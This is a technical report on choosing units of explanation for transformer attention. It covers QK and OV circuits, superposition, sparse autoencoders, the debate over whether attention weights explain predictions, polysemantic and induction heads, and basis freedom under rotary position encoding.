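# Choosing interpretable units in transformer attention: features, bases and explanation

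## What attention computes and what a unit of explanation is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and attention is the part of it that moves information from one position in a text to another. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use the numbers inside such a network to work out how it arrives at its output. Researchers do this by identifying parts of the computation and describing what each one did. An attention layer has many candidate parts, so they must first choose which to use. In this report, a "unit" is whatever an explanation treats as one part of the computation.

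Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The model makes its prediction from the numbers it holds at the last word, and nothing about "Aunt" alone favours Sally over Polly, so information about the name must have come from earlier in the text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's earlier method could show only a strong direct link from the "Sally" in the prompt to the output. That amounts to saying that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The paper doesn't count this as a useful explanation, and it does leave out why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

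### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for translating between English and German. Tokens match words only roughly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be a single token with a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. For the Aunt Sally prompt, we assume that every word and punctuation mark is one token, which gives fourteen positions, with the first "Sally" at position 6 and the final "Aunt" at position 14.

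The model begins by looking up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. In the original transformer $d$ was 512; in large models it can run into the tens of thousands. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. "Reading" here means multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, and "writing" means adding a result back. A standard layer does this twice, first with an attention block and then with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), so that after $\ell$ layers the stream is a plain sum:

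$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

A final matrix turns the last vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a "neuron") and multiplies by a second matrix. It does this separately at each position, so a model with only MLPs would have to predict the word after the final "Aunt" from "Aunt" alone. Any information about "Sally" at position 14 got there through attention.

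### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with four learned matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape $d_h \times d$, and each maps the residual stream to a much shorter vector. $W_O$ has shape $d \times d_h$ and maps the result back to full length. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer with $d_h = 64$. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer, one head computes the following.

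1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position.
2. For a query position $i$ and each key position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes the attention score $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. A mask rules out later positions, so no information flows backwards from text the model has yet to predict.
3. The softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are positive and sum to one; together they make up the attention pattern.
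4. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Attention divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the softmax into a region where its output barely responds to changes in the scores, stalling training.

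The softmax weights each position according to how its score compares with the others. If three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A high score at "Sally" therefore never fully explains why a head attends to "Sally"; the scores at the other positions must also be lower.

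The 2017 paper described a layer as stacking the short result vectors of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. In the 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and pointed out that the layer's output is then the sum of what each head would output by itself. This matters a good deal for interpretation because it makes the single head look like a natural part to name.

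### Where a head looks and what it writes

Put the five steps into a single expression and the head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines the attention scores and therefore where the head attends. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Both matrices are $d \times d$, but their rank is at most $d_h$ because each factors through the head's $d_h$-dimensional space. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and their coordinates are partly arbitrary.

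The separation between the QK and OV matrices can cause errors. In small one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix lets "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV matrix then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. The words the OV matrix promotes depend only on the attended word, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and report that they are common.

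Two algebraic facts about these formulas carry much of the later argument. The first is that the score is bilinear. With the key side held fixed it is linear in $x_i$, and with the query side held fixed it is linear in $x_j$. So if each vector is a sum of two pieces, the score splits without remainder into four terms:

$$(a+b)^\top W_{QK}\,(c+e) = a^\top W_{QK}\,c + a^\top W_{QK}\,e + b^\top W_{QK}\,c + b^\top W_{QK}\,e$$

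*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies this by splitting the query and the key each into an average and a token-specific remainder. The term that pairs the average query with the token-specific part of the key picks out tokens the head attends to regardless of the query. The term that pairs the two token-specific parts picks out particular combinations of query token and key token. More generally, splitting one side into $m$ pieces and the other into $n$ gives $mn$ terms.

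The second fact is that a head's output is linear in its inputs if the attention pattern $A$ is held fixed. The head as a whole is not linear, because $A$ itself depends on the inputs through the softmax. With $A$ fixed, $\text{out}_i$ is a sum of vectors $x_j$, each multiplied by a constant matrix and a constant weight. The 2021 framework presents this as a thought experiment in which a researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern, then runs it again with the recorded patterns in place. In the second run of an attention-only model, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the researcher can split an output exactly among its sources. But this analysis takes the patterns as given, so it can trace a contribution from "Sally" to "Sally" without explaining why the head attended there.

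Most real models normalise the residual stream before each read. This amounts to applying a fixed linear map, a constant shift and one scale factor that varies with the input. Analysts usually fold the fixed parts into the neighbouring matrices and treat the scale factor as a constant.

Position is the other complication. Rotary position encoding, which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a core component of modern transformers, rotates each query and key by angles that grow with its position. Position then affects their dot product only through the distance between them, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains. A head therefore has, in effect, a slightly different QK matrix for every distance, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, where $R$ is a rotation.

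### Features and superposition

Each $x_i$ is a list of numbers, so "$x_{14}$ matched $x_6$" explains little unless the vectors are broken into parts that stand for something. A feature, here, is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, with a strength at each position. An activation is then roughly the sum of feature directions weighted by their strengths, $x \approx \sum_m a_m f_m$. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

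The notion of a feature is less settled than the formula makes it look. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions and find none fully satisfactory. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical structure that a protein model has discovered but no chemist has yet recognised. They settle loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add the requirement that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect what the model does with it. The claim that features are directions is itself a hypothesis. The survey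 treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists published counterexamples.

Why not take the individual coordinates as features? In the middle of an MLP this is at least a sensible thing to try, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes those axes special. Nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream, or of queries, keys and values. And even in MLPs the attempt often fails. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several properties with no apparent connection. (The word applies just as well to a head or any other unit that takes part in several unrelated jobs.)

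The usual account of this is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare and the extra capacity can outweigh it. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

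That result establishes that superposition occurs in small networks on synthetic data. For large language models, it remains a popular hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when the features do not outnumber the neurons. A related idea, attention superposition, is that single attention tasks are spread over several heads.

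### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations really are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

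ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ has several times as many entries as $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over activations from a large body of text. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sum of the entries of $z$ with weight $\lambda$, pushes most entries to zero. Counting the active entries would be the more direct penalty, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow. Designers also usually fix the length of the decoder columns at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all of $z$, lengthen the columns to compensate and lower its penalty without becoming any sparser. Even so, the penalty makes the SAE understate how strongly a feature is present. One popular variant drops it and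 simply keeps the $k$ largest entries, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

This loss has no term for meaning, so researchers label the entries of $z$ afterwards by looking at the texts on which each entry is large. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so an exact account of $x$ in terms of SAE features always includes an error term, $x - \hat{x}$.

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for an MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x^{\text{in}}$ and learns to predict the MLP's output $x^{\text{out}}$, with loss $\lVert x^{\text{out}} - \hat{x}^{\text{out}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. We can then read from the weights which inputs activate each feature and what that feature adds to the residual stream.

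### Three ways to find out what a unit does

Ablation removes a unit, or replaces it with its average, to see how the model's output changes. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from a different run, such as one where the first aunt's name is "Polly", and measures how much a chosen quantity changes, such as the logit of "Sally" minus that of "Polly". Attribution calculates each unit's share of the output, for instance by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to a unit by the change in that unit. This takes much less computation than intervening on every unit in turn, but it is only approximate where the model is not linear.

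All three need a list of units before they can start.

### The same layer, cut in different ways

By the formula above, a layer with twelve heads adds to the final "Aunt" the sum of $A^h_{14,j}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$ over heads and positions, which has $12 \times 14 = 168$ vectors. These can be grouped by head into twelve parts or by position into fourteen. Writing each $x_j$ in dictionary features gives thousands of smaller terms, which can be regrouped by input feature regardless of head. The matrices themselves can also be split. Attention scores can be split in just as many ways. With 32 active features at each of two positions, one head's score is a sum of 1,024 terms, one for each feature pair, before counting errors and constant terms.

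Researchers have tried several kinds of unit for explaining attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) lists earlier work that described where heads attend in terms of SAE features, linear probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a property the researcher chose in advance), learned sparse masks and singular vectors of the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes that most studies have used heads as their units, although a layer can spread one computation over several heads. It proposes using pieces of the weight matrices that span multiple heads instead.

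These lists all sum to the same vector, up to an error term, so the sum alone cannot tell us which list to use. Barez and colleagues warn that even two dictionaries of the same kind may reconstruct activations equally well but contain different features. Yet the lists lead to different explanations of "Sally". One explanation might be that a certain head copied a name from position 6. Another might be that a feature at position 14 interacted with a feature at position 6 through several heads, no single one of which was essential. These explanations imply different ablation results and different sets of other prompts that would trigger the same mechanism, so at most one of them can be right about the model. The difficulty is to find units for which such claims hold up when tested, and which are few enough for a person to follow.

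## Attention weights and whole heads as units

The oldest way to explain what attention did is to shade each word of the text by its attention weight. The unit is then one entry of the attention pattern, and the explanation of an output is a list of words ranked by weight. Researchers did this before the transformer existed, using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. They added a single attention layer to these networks and often presented the heat maps as accounts of how the network reached its answer.

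### Do heavy weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption. Their main model used a bidirectional recurrent network to compute a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word in a text. Attention assigned each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and an output layer made its prediction from $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. They used "explanation" to mean a faithful explanation, one that indicates why the model made its prediction. They argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

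To test the first expectation, they measured the slope of the output with respect to each word and how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then compared the word rankings from these measures with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement between attention and the slopes averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, but only about 0.1 when the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that handles each word separately.

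Jain and Wallace also shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would barely change the prediction (by at most 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while the search found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Every dataset had many such cases. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital discharge notes, where changing the weights on positive cases did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few telltale words settle those cases.

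Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the rest of their argument. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights one text at a time, without training a model to produce the alternatives, while the rest of the network had learned to work with the original weights. An average IMDb review also has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so many weightings should give the same number.

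Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced all the attention weights to be equal. This barely reduced the network's performance on the two news datasets, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains the network's predictions. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points. For negative examples in the diabetes dataset, the weights varied so much between runs that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

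Next they trained an adversary, a complete second network that had to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible across the whole dataset. This worked. On IMDb one adversary scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, and its weights were an average distance of 0.615 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that sees one word at a time, without context. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

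| Dataset | Original network, learned weights | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

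On the two film datasets, the adversary's weights were worse than no weighting at all. The original weights helped on every dataset, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. But this is evidence more about the words than about how the original network used them.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness, which they took to require that very different weights shouldn't explain the same prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish this from plausibility, which requires only a reasonable rationale, as assessed by human judges. Alternative weights count against a faithful explanation but not a plausible one, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the results from their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability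 room* (2020) observes that both sides were asking which input words mattered most, and that other methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran human studies on tasks where weights do correlate with importance, and concluded that attention still failed to increase trust in the model.

These experiments used one attention layer on a recurrent network, so the numbers don't carry over to transformers, but the likely cause of the problem does. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused it, since $h_t$ can contain information from every word in the text, in which case a weight on $h_t$ is not a weight on word $t$. A transformer's residual stream also mixes information across positions, and does so again at every layer.

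*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads, describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. A heat map would have highlighted "a", even though the word itself has nothing to do with the mismatch.

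An attention weight also doesn't show what the head writes. A large weight has almost no effect if the OV matrix maps the vector being weighted close to zero.

### Heads with a job

If a single attention weight is too small a unit, the whole head is the next natural choice. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that such heads account for much of a model's ability to predict text better when it has more context. The evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

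In the Aunt Sally prompt, an induction head has to attend from the final "Aunt" at position 14 to "Sally" at position 6, the word after the earlier "Aunt". It can't do this alone, because the vector for "Sally" initially contains no information about the word before it. A pure induction circuit would solve this with two heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from position 6 to position 5. It adds a record to the stream at position 6 that the preceding word was "Aunt".
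2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 14 from "Aunt" and its key at position 6 from that record. The two match, so the attention score is high.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Sally" from position 6 to position 14, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Write $t$ for a token's starting vector, $P$ for the previous-token head and $I$ for the induction head. After step 1, $x_6$ contains $t_{\text{Sally}} + W_{OV}^{P}\, t_{\text{Aunt}}$. Since the score is bilinear, one of its terms (before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) is

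$$t_{\text{Aunt}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{I}\, W_{OV}^{P}\; t_{\text{Aunt}}$$

The circuit works if the product $W_{QK}^{I} W_{OV}^{P}$ gives a large number whenever the same token is on both sides. This doesn't depend on the token being "Aunt", so the circuit can continue pairs that never occurred in training. We can't explain the second head's attention pattern from its own weights alone, because one of the two tokens it compares reaches it through the first head.

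Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, extended this kind of account to a whole task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. In their account, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the final position, where it steers the queries of later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

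Parts of the account also don't fit the idea that each head has one distinct function. Several name movers perform the same function, and when the researchers disabled them, other heads that had contributed little took over. An ablation can therefore make a head look dispensable even when it contributes to the output. Other heads, called "negative" name movers, lowered the logit of the correct name.

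*Copy Suppression* explains one of these, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), by examining it on the whole training distribution. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head suppresses that token. This improves the model's calibration overall, but it hurts when the repeated token is the right answer, as "Mary" is here. The mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. The head looks simpler across the whole distribution than it did on a single task.

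### Heads with several jobs

For most heads, the broader view seems to make things more complicated. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Gould and colleagues for the finding that these heads also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. Incrementing days and numbers could count as one job, but acronyms are harder to fit into it.

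A 2024 inspection of GPT-2 small by Krzyzanowski and others produced a short description for each of the 144 heads, but most descriptions listed several things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the heads are *polysemantic*. He and colleagues also cite the inspection, but they misreport the result, saying that attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads failed.

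The "over 90%" figure depends a good deal on how the annotator counted jobs. For each head, the annotator looked at the ten sparse autoencoder features to which the head seemed to contribute most, and judged whether all ten belonged together. They did for 14 heads (9.7%) and didn't for the other 130. Of those 130, eight had only one or two features that didn't fit, and another four had features that fell neatly into two groups. Ten features is a small sample, so a head that passes may still have other jobs. The test can also be too strict. The annotator counted head 5.10 as polysemantic because some of its features track unrelated contexts, but one could just as well call it a general context head, since all ten features track the context of a passage and promote related words.

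Experiments that remove heads also support the verdict for at least one head, 10.2. Its features suggested that it both copies numbers and completes web addresses. Removing it increased the model's error on artificial test sets for both tasks, clearly more than removing other heads in the layer did.

Luger and colleagues found a cleaner example, a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had identified it as helping to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it has two other behaviours. When the tokenizer splits a year, the head attends from the second piece to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and it does the same for long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers saw. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a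 set of vectors varies most, the behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

Even then they couldn't fully predict the head's behavior. Its attention is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by trying every year in a fixed prompt.

### Attention superposition

Attention may store its tasks the way a layer is thought to store features, in overlapping directions. Suppose an attention layer really performs $m$ tasks, each with its own attention pattern $A^t$ and OV matrix $W^t$, so that its output at position $i$ is $\sum_t \sum_j A^t_{ij} W^t x_j$. The tasks are in attention superposition if single tasks are spread over several heads *and* single heads take part in several tasks.

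Both conditions are needed. Three heads that do only induction share a task, but none of them is overloaded. Luger and colleagues point out that a polysemantic head isn't enough either. An MLP neuron writes to a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write to as many as $d_h$ independent directions, so it can do unrelated jobs and keep their results separate without relying on other heads.

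The first demonstration of the idea turned out to be ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer models on rules such as "if 0 came earlier, predict 4 when the current token is 1 and 5 when it is 2". One head can't learn both predictions because what it writes depends only on the attended token, as in the "keep … in bay" errors. The trained models spread each rule over at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

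Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can learn a large number of such rules without error. One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared, so it promotes 4 after every 1. The other attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is missing, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, cancelling it. Together, the heads promote 4 after 1 only when 0 has appeared. Someone who studied only the first head would have thought that it ignored half of the rule. Trained models divide the rules between the heads less cleanly, but the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word.

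The better-known toy model came in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built the tasks in from the start. They generated five random OV matrices and kept them fixed. For each example they drew random vectors for the positions and five random attention patterns. The patterns and matrices were sparse, meaning mostly zeros. The correct output was the sum of all five tasks, passed through a ReLU. A model with only two heads then had to reproduce it. All it could learn was a mixing matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which combined both the patterns and the OV matrices:

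$$\tilde A^h = \sum_{t=1}^{5} M_{ht} A^t, \qquad \tilde W^h = \sum_{t=1}^{5} M_{ht} W^t$$

If we write $m_t$ for column $t$ of $M$, which is a point in the plane, and multiply out the two heads' output before the ReLU, we get

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\sum_j \tilde A^h_{ij}\,\tilde W^h x_j \;=\; \sum_{t,u} (m_t \cdot m_u) \sum_j A^t_{ij}\, W^u x_j$$

The terms with $t = u$ are the five correct tasks, and they are scaled correctly if every $m_t$ has length one. The other terms are interference, where the model moves information along task $t$'s pattern but processes it with task $u$'s matrix. They vanish only if the five columns are mutually perpendicular, which is impossible in a plane, just as it is for five features in two dimensions. For example, columns spaced evenly around a circle would have dot products of 0.31 with their neighbours and −0.81 with the rest.

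The trained columns, when plotted, strongly resembled the geometric patterns from the 2022 toy model of features. Making the OV matrices dense tended to remove the superposition. This fits the formula, because a sparse $W^u$ produces mostly zeros, so interference affects few output entries, and the ReLU removes some of the interference that remains.

The toy model shows that training can pack five attention tasks into two heads if the tasks are sparse. But the model receives the five true patterns as input and only has to mix them. It has no QK matrices or softmax, so it doesn't show that real heads could compute such mixtures, and it can use negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce. The researchers also built in the five tasks, whereas it is disputed whether a language model has such tasks at all. He et al. list this result under attention superposition "in the wild", which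 overstates it.

The evidence for superposition across heads in real models is suggestive. He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the units in their replacement for attention layers span several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained units that could draw on any mixture of a layer's attention patterns and compared them with units tied to a single head. At the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active units, and its units attended between unrelated tokens more often. They called this a "moderate update" towards the hypothesis. Several similar heads doing one job in parallel would also explain the extra units, but it would be harder to explain the attention between unrelated tokens that way. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of a task in superposition across heads in a real language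 model.

### Several jobs or one abstract job

A long list of behaviours may also mean that the head does one thing and we have described it too concretely. Induction shows how this can happen. A middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The two words are different tokens that rhyme, and the head then copies the line break. Someone who knew induction only as matching repeated tokens might have recorded this as a separate behaviour for poetry.

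The hardest case that Luger and colleagues examined is a head that earlier work had described as picking the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It also responded to sentiment classification and to dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its OV matrix copied content from the attended position, and its QK matrix matched something like "relevant content" at that position with "about to produce that content" at the query. The features were different each time, and the multiple-choice features never occurred together with the sentiment features. It is unclear whether this counts as one job or three.

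When clustered, the vectors of the line-width head separated into groups, while those of the answer head formed one continuous cloud. This is weak evidence, since the main directions of variation needn't be the ones that affect the attention score. The heads' own weights give stronger evidence. Several kinds of "this is the relevant content" feature are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the answer head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head responds to them in much the same way. In the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer head has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples.

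A stricter test would be to write down the head's supposed job and check that description against every kind of text on which the head is active. "Produces relevant content" is too vague to test this way, because almost anything would fit. Even a precise description can fail on some of that text. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" seems to detect places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 constructed sentences about five cities, the country's name attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the country's own. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places.

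The most direct test is to split a head into several. If the line-width head has three jobs, researchers should be able to find weights for three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original's output. Luger and colleagues expect the answer head to remain a single unit under a good decomposition, though one that needs many dimensions to describe. They list splitting even one polysemantic head as future work.

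## Directions inside a head: free choices of basis, singular vectors and subspaces

If one head can do several jobs, a unit of explanation may have to be smaller than a head. A head compares queries and keys in a space of $d_h$ dimensions, typically 64 or 128. We can rule out the individual coordinates of this space as units without running an experiment, because nothing in the model's behaviour determines what each coordinate is. For example, we can't treat coordinate 12 of the query as a unit that means "a name comes next".

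### What the model leaves open

Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$. Replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $M$. Every query $q$ becomes $Mq$ and every key $k$ becomes $M^{-\top}k$, but their dot product stays the same:

$$(Mq)^\top (M^{-\top}k) = q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} k = q^\top k$$

Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 100 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 100 leaves the model's output unchanged on every text. So does mixing all 64 query coordinates with an invertible matrix, provided the keys are transformed to compensate. Only the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ matters, so a label on a single query or key coordinate describes an accident of training. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$, for any invertible $N$, leaves the OV matrix unchanged.

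Conversely, if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK matrix, two sets of weights that compute the same attention layer can differ only by these changes of basis and by the order of the heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates this result from earlier work.

The free choice of $M$ accounts for a sixteenth of one head's query and key weights in the base transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, or 4,096 of 65,536 numbers. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) gives the fraction as $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads that divide the model's width between them.

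The residual stream has no fixed axes either. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave as before. A rotation $O$ turns the QK matrix into $O W_{QK} O^\top$, so its entries mean nothing on their own. Rotation preserves lengths and angles. Stretching the stream could change the model's behaviour, even with matching changes to the matrices, because the normalisation step before each layer depends on the length of the vector.

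### Rotary encoding narrows the choice

Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom in $M$. It groups the $d_h$ coordinates of queries and keys into pairs, called frequency planes, and rotates each plane at its own rate as the position changes. After a change of basis, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $q^\top M^\top R_{j-i} M^{-\top} k$. This equals the original $q^\top R_{j-i} k$ at every distance only if $M^\top$ commutes with all the rotations.

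When rotary position embeddings rotate every plane at a different rate, a change of basis $M$ in the queries and keys preserves the attention scores only if it rotates and rescales each plane separately, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives. If several planes share a rate, $M$ can also mix those planes. With different rates, each plane has two free numbers, an angle and a scale, so a head with $d_h = 64$ has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the queries and keys have no other freedom. The value and output matrices keep all 4,096 free numbers because no rotation is applied between them.

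The model itself therefore fixes the frequency planes, and the score is the sum of one well-defined contribution from each plane. The two coordinates within a plane are still arbitrary, and so is the length of the query's part in it, since $M$ can lengthen that part and shorten the key's part to match.

Quantities that don't depend on $M$ can tell us something about a head without running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines one that compares the part of the QK matrix that changes with distance to the matrix at distance zero:

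$$\rho = \underset{\Delta = 1, 2, 4, \dots}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R_\Delta - I) W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

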